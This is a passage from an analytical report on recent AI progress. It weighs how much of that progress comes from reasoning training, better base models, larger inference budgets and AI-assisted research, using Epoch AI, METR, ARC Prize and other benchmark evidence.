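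A different approach is to compare pairs of models that differ mainly in their reasoning training. Epoch AI did this in 2025 using the compute-equivalent gain:

*compute-equivalent gain = training compute a conventional model would need to match the reasoning model ÷ training compute the conventional model actually used*

Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's conventional models against their pre-training compute, then used it to estimate how much pre-training would have produced o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science questions, the estimate was about nine times what GPT-4o had used, even though reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute. A company that quadrupled its training compute every year would take about 19 months to get the same improvement from pre-training alone.

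Epoch also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the assumption that the second was the first plus some reasoning training. The gains ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. Since users can switch extended thinking on and off in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch could separate the effect of the training from the effect of longer answers, and found that they contributed about equally. The two effects multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each. The separation is only rough, because the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one even without extended thinking.

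This is better evidence of a causal effect than the trend lines, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A reasoning model's score often lies near the flat top of the S-curve, where a few points correspond to a huge difference in compute. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly which base model each reasoning model came from. Epoch also left out improvements in pre-training methods, and it thinks this omission could make its estimates too low. The gain also varies between tests, and about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement.

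Comparisons between later models are harder to interpret because more things changed. Todd's essay gave the example of Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that scored 27% on Humanity's Last Exam in February 2025, compared with 9% for o1. Deep Research could search the web and analyse data, so part of this difference came from its tools. Scores also depend on the harness, as the experiments on agents showed, and on training aimed at the kind of task on the test.

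A small model's gains can also come from a larger, unreleased model. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, describes a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished training a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but instead of releasing it, used it to produce training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help train Sonnet through reinforcement learning. If this is true, some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ability came from a bigger pre-training run.

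Larger training runs are also a rival explanation for some of the recent jumps. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks the sudden improvement in hacking and other agentic work that came with Claude Mythos might be the start of an acceleration. But he notes that it is a single data point and might reflect an increase in training compute too large for Anthropic to repeat.

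### How much came from better base models?

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* contains some of the most useful evidence on this, because it reports how good the company's models were before reasoning training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of text that it did not see in training. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which is the average of

*−ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)*

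GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model from 2026 about 0.76, where lower is better. These scores correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 37%, 40%, and 47% for the correct next token. The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase. Writing out a chain of thought doesn't improve this score, so it measures progress in pre-training separately from progress in reasoning.

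Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after the base model, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. GPT-4's time horizon was 4 minutes, while Lee's figures imply about 6 hours for GPT-5.2. Both measures mostly concern code, so OpenAI's models became able to do programming tasks about 90 times as long while their base models became only slightly better at predicting code.

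There are three reasons for caution. First, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, when it released GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token contains more information and is harder to predict. An equally good model would then score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, which would hide two years of progress at that period's rate. Second, there was little test text, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement, although Mowshowitz doubts it. Third, companies may have used better pre-training to make models cheaper at the same level of ability. Understanding AI describes mid-sized models from 2024 that matched much larger predecessors, and cheaper models make long chains of thought more affordable.

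Even allowing for all this, the figures support the claim that reasoning and other later training drove most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025, but they don't support extending that claim to 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), found that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

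Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says OpenAI's data confirm that pre-training still produces improvements. Many people thought otherwise in late 2024, after the press reported that all three leading laboratories were disappointed with their latest large training runs. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and links OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics to an upgrade to the model that scored about 0.76. The 2026 gains therefore came from both better base models and better reasoning, and nobody has published a comparison that would show how much each contributed.

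This weakens the claim that reasoning training is responsible for recent progress, but not the claim that progress is fast. If anything, having two sources of improvement makes continued progress more likely than having one, because if either slows down, the other can continue.

A better base model does not always make a more useful system. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, continued the rapid improvement in perplexity. Mowshowitz judged it more intelligent than earlier models but worse in many practical respects, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. That is one user's opinion, but it illustrates how much a system's usefulness depends on the training that comes after the base model.

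### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If better models help build even better ones, modest progress in reasoning could bring general intelligence much closer. AI research also suits reasoning models, since much of it consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results.

According to the laboratories' own figures, models now do a lot of this work. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. It later said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, though its own models made these ratings. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Humans still direct this work. None of these figures measures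 how much faster the research goes, because a model could write 80% of the code while researchers spent the time they saved correcting it or waiting for experiments.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the total output of a researcher at the company, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR, where Kwa works, disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

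Controlled trials have shown smaller effects. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on tasks done by experienced open-source developers, and found that the tools made the developers 19% slower. In a later study, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because the developers and tasks that gain most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment. This later study also predates the models of mid-2026, so it is only weak evidence about the effect of current tools.

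The speed at which the models themselves improve is the most relevant quantity for the argument. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic's estimates stayed below this threshold for most of 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz traces them from at least 1.5 times the earlier rate in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 times in that for Claude Haiku 5.5. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so by its own account it had not yet found a sustained doubling.

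The most detailed outside evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out the same week. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and examining results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate had risen 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

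The estimate depends on which models are included and how the data are analysed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz adds that the released models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos, and that a continuing acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

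Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports other caveats from METR that bear on the case for general intelligence. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to know by how much.

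Staff at Anthropic gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, the effect on the company could be much smaller. If AI made 55% of the work in a project 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole project would go only about twice as fast. The unchanged part could easily consist of waiting for experiments to finish or for computers to run them on.

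Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already passed its threshold, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Without compounding, a constant doubled speed would bring two years of progress every year, a large change but not a runaway one. For the acceleration to compound, each generation of models has to speed up research further, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

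METR's data cover too short a period to show whether this is happening. At Anthropic, AI still contributed mainly by assisting researchers, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion. It had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

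## How much of the progress is bought with larger inference budgets?

METR looked for bottlenecks at one company over the next 12 months. An older and more general doubt is that a company can report a higher score by spending more on every answer. Accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of inference compute, so each further gain costs a multiple of the last.

Suppose each tenfold increase in inference compute adds 10 percentage points to a model's score. Going from 50% to 90% then makes each answer 10,000 times as expensive, so an answer that cost 10 cents costs $1,000. Few questions are worth that much, and the user pays for every answer, whereas a company pays for training once.

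But prices also fall. If the price of 90% performance falls tenfold every year, the original 10 cents will buy it after four years. If it falls fivefold, that will take nearly six years. The strength of the objection depends on how steep the curve is and how fast prices fall, and there is evidence on both.

### From o1-preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro

ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's first set of coloured-grid puzzles, is the best-documented case because ARC Prize publishes costs as well as scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o1-preview solved 21.2% of the public puzzles, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a conventional model, solved 21% in about a tenth of the time o1-preview took.

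ARC Prize also doubted that o1's smooth curve on the AIME meant much. Ryan Greenblatt had found the same kind of curve with GPT-4o, and scored 43%, by having it write up to 2,048 small programs for each ARC puzzle and checking them against the puzzle's worked examples. Brute-force search produces similar curves, and according to ARC Prize it can solve at least half of the puzzles without AI. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* agrees that it is hard to tell o1's scaling from brute force on a chart with a logarithmic axis, although its author guesses that o1 was doing better.

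o3 was harder to dismiss. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview version scored 75.7% with 6 attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much compute. Dividing the tokens by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 per attempt in both runs, so the extra compute went on more attempts and not on longer ones. It bought 12 points, or about 5 for each tenfold increase. If that trend had continued, reaching 98% would have cost roughly another hundred times as much.

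The dollar cost of these runs is less certain than the compute. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that ARC Prize first estimated the larger run at about $3,000 a puzzle and later, in spring 2025, at possibly $30,000. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to the token price of a related product, o3-pro, which gives $4,560 for the larger run and $26 for the smaller one. These estimates are all for the same work, so the apparent fall in cost since o3 depends heavily on which estimate one starts from. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

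Later systems did much better for much less money. ARC Prize's *Reflecting on Frontier AI Reasoning Systems* gives results for the version of o3 that OpenAI released, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, covers two more recent models. The figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
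|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3 as released (high setting) | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

GPT-5.2 Pro cost about 390 times less than the larger o3 run. The survey attributes this mainly to fewer parallel attempts, not to algorithmic breakthroughs. That probably explains why the gap in cost is so large, since the larger o3 run spent far more than the six-attempt run to gain only 12 points. But making fewer attempts doesn't explain a higher score, and GPT-5.2 Pro also beat o3's six-attempt run by 15 points at less than half the cost. The fairest comparison is between the released o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both cost about 50 cents a puzzle, but o3 scored 60.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98%, so a larger budget can't explain the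 difference.

Familiarity with the puzzles may explain some of the progress. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training set, and Gemini 3 apparently used the colour code without being given it. A narrow system can also solve some of these puzzles very cheaply. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a system with 150 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on puzzles of this type. It solved 29.5% of the public set, more than o1-preview, at $0.0007 per puzzle.

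Better harnesses also helped. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that a general-purpose model with no training for the benchmark scored 57.5% at $0.25 a puzzle. A 2024 system scored 53.6% at about $29 a puzzle, although the two tests followed different rules.

### Ord's case

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Toby Ord argues that reasoning models improved mainly because they use more inference compute. Epoch AI had attributed half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains to training and half to longer answers, but it did not adjust for the extra tokens the model wrote with extended thinking turned off. Ord corrects for this by drawing a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different chain lengths and measuring how far the older model falls below it. This gap is the benefit of training when the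 number of tokens is held fixed, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer chains.

On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, training added 6 points and longer chains of reasoning added 28, or 82% of the total gain. Longer chains accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for the AIME. The chains were up to 30 times as long, and users pay for the added length with each query.

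Training still mattered because, as Ord says, reinforcement learning enabled the model to use such long chains productively. His percentages are a better guide to how much of the improvement requires extra compute for each answer than to how much training contributed.

Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, then examines the gains from more reinforcement learning. OpenAI published o1 charts for both inference compute and training compute, each covering about a hundredfold increase. The AIME score rose from 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning. The second slope is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take about 100² = 10,000 times as much compute. In a later chart spanning o1 and o3, the score rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which fits this estimate.

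Ord also compares this with pre-training, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied compute by about 100. He cites estimates that matching one such step takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. This is close to MIRI's figure, which implies 625 times because it equates each tenfold increase in pre-training compute with a 25-fold increase in inference compute. If reinforcement learning compute must grow by twice as many factors of ten as inference compute for the same gain, matching one GPT step would take 1,000² = 1,000,000 times as much of it.

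Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes with longer chains of reasoning, but disputes how long the added cost lasts. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one's reasoning (distillation) and can teach models to reason more concisely. Better chips and serving software reduce the cost further.

In Epoch AI's example, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall 5 to 10 times a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns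 that distilled models tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the cost of real work may fall more slowly.

Epoch AI also thinks the evidence on reinforcement learning is too limited to support the 10,000 figure. The charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and a better training method could change the slope. In one smaller experiment, a newer method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. If the same were true of frontier models, the required increase would drop from 10,000 times to less than 100, because doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold steps. Ord's o3 chart makes his estimate reasonable for OpenAI's methods at the time, but it provides little evidence about the methods of late 2026.

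Ord and Epoch AI are partly answering different questions. Ord asks how much the best performance available at a given time costs, while Epoch AI asks how that cost changes afterwards. Ord's question matters more for predicting when some system will pass a test of general intelligence, and Epoch AI's matters more for predicting when many people will use such a system.

### Prices fall while bills rise

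In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark scores with archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the cost of reaching a given score fell about fivefold a year on GPQA Diamond and twelvefold on OTIS Mock AIME. The estimate was also about fivefold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, but the data were so sparse that the cost may not have fallen at all. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

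Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. If prices fall tenfold but a new record takes 100 times as much inference, the record costs ten times as much as the previous one.

To estimate how much progress was bought, Gundlach and colleagues fitted scores to the equation

*ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + b × time + c × ln(price)*

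and then fitted it again without the price term. If b is much smaller when the equation includes price, then much of the apparent progress went along with higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, b was 1.30 a year without price and 0.68 with it. A model that starts at 50% would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. On the other two benchmarks, b fell by less than a fifth. The regression shows only a correlation, and when Gundlach and colleagues repeated it on just the seven GPQA Diamond record-holders, including price made no difference. Seven models are too few to settle the matter, especially as price and date rose together.

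The AIME result and Ord's analysis can both be right, even though Ord attributed 92% of one model's gain on the same problems to longer chains. Ord held the model fixed and varied the number of tokens, while Gundlach and colleagues compared many models over time. Long chains may have been essential, but later models could produce them so cheaply that most of the progress did not need a bigger budget.

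Other estimates of the price decline are much smaller. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that the price per token at constant quality fell only about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, and not at all in the last seven months of that period. This index averages list prices across the whole market, including many models that a cost-conscious buyer would avoid. Zhu contrasts it with work by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, who looked for the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. They estimated that this cost has fallen thirteenfold each year since 2023.

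The last column below applies each rate to the 10,000-fold increase in the opening example.

| Estimate | What it follows | Annual fall in price | Time to fall 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given performance | 13 times | 3.6 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cheapest models at a given score | 5 to 10 times | 4 to 5.7 years |
| Zhu | List price per token at constant quality | 1.7 times | 18 years |

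The price per token can mislead because a reasoning model may use many more tokens. Zhu therefore also tried to measure the price per completed task, but the November 2026 version of the paper withdraws an earlier finding that this price had fallen. In one estimate, the logarithm of the price rose by 0.31 a year, with an interval from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45. Zhu's data can't confirm or refute Emberson and Roodman's estimate, because they include only 14 of the 87 models behind it and each model's token use was measured only once, in the summer of 2026.

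Higher inference spending is also less worrying if the model is doing more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes this point about the increase in compute per task. If a model costs ten times as much to run on a job that would take a person ten times as long, its cost relative to the person's is unchanged. AISI's finding that token use grows no faster than human time is consistent with this.

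In a separate post, Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of the human cost, and that this share has not increased as models have improved. For a 12-hour task at a wage of $100 an hour, the model would cost $36 instead of $1,200. At a 50% success rate, a user might need two attempts on average, or $72, plus the cost of checking them. Checking could easily cost more than the attempts, but the compute would still be cheap.

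### Comparing models at equal budgets

A single score is one point on a curve of accuracy against compute. Suppose model A scores 60% for $1 and model B scores 65% for $10. B has the higher score, but if A gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in spending, it would score 70% for $10. ARC Prize argues that developers should always report scores and costs together, because they can raise accuracy by spending more.

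A slightly higher benchmark score can cost much more. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports the cost of running several models on an index of ten benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53 points for $2,486 and the open model GLM-5 scored 50 for $547, so Claude scored three points higher at about 4.5 times the cost. These results don't show whether GLM-5 would catch up with a larger budget, since its score might already have stopped rising with more spending. Evaluators would need to test both models at several budgets to find out.

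They also have to decide which budget to equalise. Models that use the same number of tokens can differ in cost, as the FrontierMath example showed, and cost can reflect a company's pricing as much as its technology. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds action efficiency, which is based on the number of moves a system makes in an unfamiliar environment. This measures how much experience the system needs, regardless of the cost of computation.

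Comparing models at equal budgets is the best way to test whether a new model is more efficient. But a small budget can understate what the new model can do, because newer models often keep improving at budgets where older ones have stopped. A forecaster who wants to know when general intelligence will first appear should also look at the highest score at any budget somebody would realistically pay for.

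### What limits the budgets

The increases in reinforcement learning that Todd described add little to total training compute only while reinforcement learning is a small share of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, multiplying it by ten raises the total from 1.01 units to 1.10, an increase of 9%. Once the two are equal, the same step raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much. Ord reads a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 as suggesting that the company had reached this point, and in October 2025 he thought its main competitors were probably not far behind.

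Ord concluded that progress from adding compute would slow down, partly because pre-training had also stalled. OpenAI's perplexity figures have since undermined the claim about pre-training, at least for its own models, which improved quickly in 2026. The arithmetic about reinforcement learning still holds, and longer tasks make the problem worse because training needs many complete attempts. As the attempts get longer, each round of training becomes slower and more expensive. Compute extrapolation would reduce the need for such long attempts.

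Inference budgets depend on how many chips exist and who else wants to use them. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects a shortage soon if current trends continue, particularly for agents that keep a lot of text in memory. Those willing to pay would pay more for the best models, and everyday users would move to smaller ones, though Epoch AI expects the smaller models to catch up quickly with today's best.

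An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models. The frontier-model agents could each work on a separate problem, but if every problem needed 1,024 simultaneous attempts, as in the larger o3 run, they could work on only about 32,000 to 167,000 problems at a time.

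## Do the gains reach unfamiliar tasks and tasks without checkable answers?

Reasoning training rewards right answers to problems that a program can check. General intelligence would also have to handle unfamiliar tasks that have a clear right answer, such as a new kind of puzzle, and tasks without one, such as designing a health system. A model could handle one kind of task and not the other.

### Why the gains might be narrow, and why they might not

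The training step makes every token in a successful attempt more probable, whatever that token contributed. It therefore reinforces both tricks that work on one type of problem, such as a standard substitution for an integral, and habits that help almost anywhere, such as splitting a problem into parts, checking a result or abandoning an approach that has failed. If the practice problems come from twenty fields, training reinforces a general habit in all twenty and a specialised trick in only one. Varied practice should therefore favour general habits, which might carry over to fields where nobody has built a verifier.

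But a habit such as checking answers may not carry over to a new field. A model can check its solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but it has no similar way to check a plan to reform a hospital. And if Kambhampati is right that models mostly recombine remembered patterns of reasoning, the gains will be limited to tasks similar to the practice problems.

*ARC-AGI-3* likewise claims that a model's reasoning is limited by its knowledge of the field, and that human reasoning isn't. This overstates the difference, since a doctor reasons about symptoms much better than a lawyer does, but the practical conclusion doesn't depend on the claim about humans. Because collecting knowledge and building verifiers is expensive, AI would automate one field after another, starting with those that repay the investment. That could transform an economy without producing a system that can handle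 unfamiliar tasks.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers at Apple tested how far the ability extends with puzzles that need no specialist knowledge (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*). They distrusted mathematics tests because models scored lower on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while human contestants scored higher, which suggests that some of the 2024 problems had leaked into the training data. With puzzles, they could also lengthen the task without changing the rules.

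| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river, never leaving an actor with another's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
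| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and R1 with V3, a conventional model built on the same base model. They took 25 samples of up to 64,000 tokens each at every puzzle size. A simulator checked every move in the final answers and in the solutions that models tried in their chains of thought.

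On the smallest puzzles, the conventional models matched or beat the reasoning models while using fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were clearly ahead. On larger ones, accuracy fell to almost zero for both kinds, though the reasoning models reached that point at slightly larger sizes. As the puzzles got harder, the reasoning models used more reasoning tokens at first, then fewer as they approached the point of collapse, even though they were mostly well below the token limit. This drop was largest in o3-mini. A model that stops early on the problems it is failing can't benefit from a larger inference budget, so these models seem to have lacked what Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

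Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution procedure for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size, which suggests that finding the method was not the hard part.

The most telling result is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. It made its first mistake after about 100 moves in Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but after only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data. These uneven failures are what we would expect if the models' skill depended on familiarity.

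### What the replies explain

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argue that the experiment measured the limits of a text-only test, not of reasoning. They point out that each move in Tower of Hanoi takes about eight tokens to write, so the 8,191 moves needed for 13 disks take about 65,500 tokens, which is over the limit. This is correct, but the models were already failing with far fewer disks. The eight-disk answer has 255 moves and needs only about 2,000 tokens, which leaves plenty of room even after the 10,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning that Khan and colleagues estimate for moderately complex tasks.

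They also point out that small errors add up. A model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time would complete all 8,191 moves only 44% of the time. Again this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose that "almost perfect" on five disks means 95%. At the same error rate per move, the model should complete the eight-disk puzzle with probability

*0.95^(255/31) ≈ 66%*

Yet almost none of the eight-disk solutions in Claude's chains of thought were right. The error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle. Claude went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten.

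Another reply, from Lawsen (2025) and cited by Khan and colleagues, is that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs, and that boat can't get six or more pairs across under the rules. Failing the unsolvable puzzles isn't evidence about a model's reasoning. But the three-pair puzzle has a solution, and Claude failed it too.

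The objection about tools is the most important for forecasting. Shojaee and colleagues did not let the models write and run code, which is how a programmer would handle thousands of repetitive moves. Khan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini failed at River Crossing without tools and sometimes labeled solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With a Python interpreter, both o4-mini and the conventional model GPT-4o solved puzzles with up to five pairs, usually by writing a program that searched the possible moves.

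The two models differed on a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four, where such a search takes too long. Both started with a flawed method. GPT-4o ran it and returned an invalid answer, while o4-mini simulated its plan, found the error and switched to a method that worked. We would expect this if reasoning training teaches a general habit of checking, but comparing two models on one puzzle can't establish that, especially since the models differ in other ways.

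A test of what an AI system can do should allow tools, because real users do, but there is a reason to remove them when testing whether a model has learned a procedure and can follow it reliably. Even then, a comparison with people would help. Few people could write out 255 moves without a mistake, and Shojaee and colleagues didn't test any people.

All of these models are now old. Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem, but he gave no data. AISI's finding that newer models keep improving with tens of millions of tokens indirectly supports him, since it is hard to reconcile with a fundamental limit on reasoning effort, although those runs allowed tools. Kambhampati accepts that newer models get further but still doubts that they learn general procedures. The original experiment is easy to repeat, and a published repeat on current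 models, with the unsolvable puzzles removed, would be better evidence than either opinion.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests unfamiliar tasks with small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To win, a player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and plan how to do it.

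ARC Prize keeps 110 of the 135 games private and made them different from the public ones. Ten people from the general public tried each game, and ARC Prize included only games that at least two of them had finished. So the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is about people as a group, and a typical person would not finish them all.

The score measures how quickly a system learns as well as whether it finishes. For each completed level,

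*level score = (actions a typical successful human needed ÷ actions the AI needed)²*

with a cap slightly above human level. Twice as many actions as a person earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, which is not the share of games it solved. A system that finished only the easy first level of every five-level game, at human speed, would have scored 6.7%, so the leading models were mostly failing the first levels or finishing them much more slowly than people would.

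Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for that model in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, only the model's own notes carry over from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, and condenses older material when the record gets long.

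| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model and the games are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the harness. This suggests that Astra failed with the Standard harness mostly because it lost track of what it had already worked out. The 99.9% run with the adapter also cost less, at $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run with the Standard harness. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

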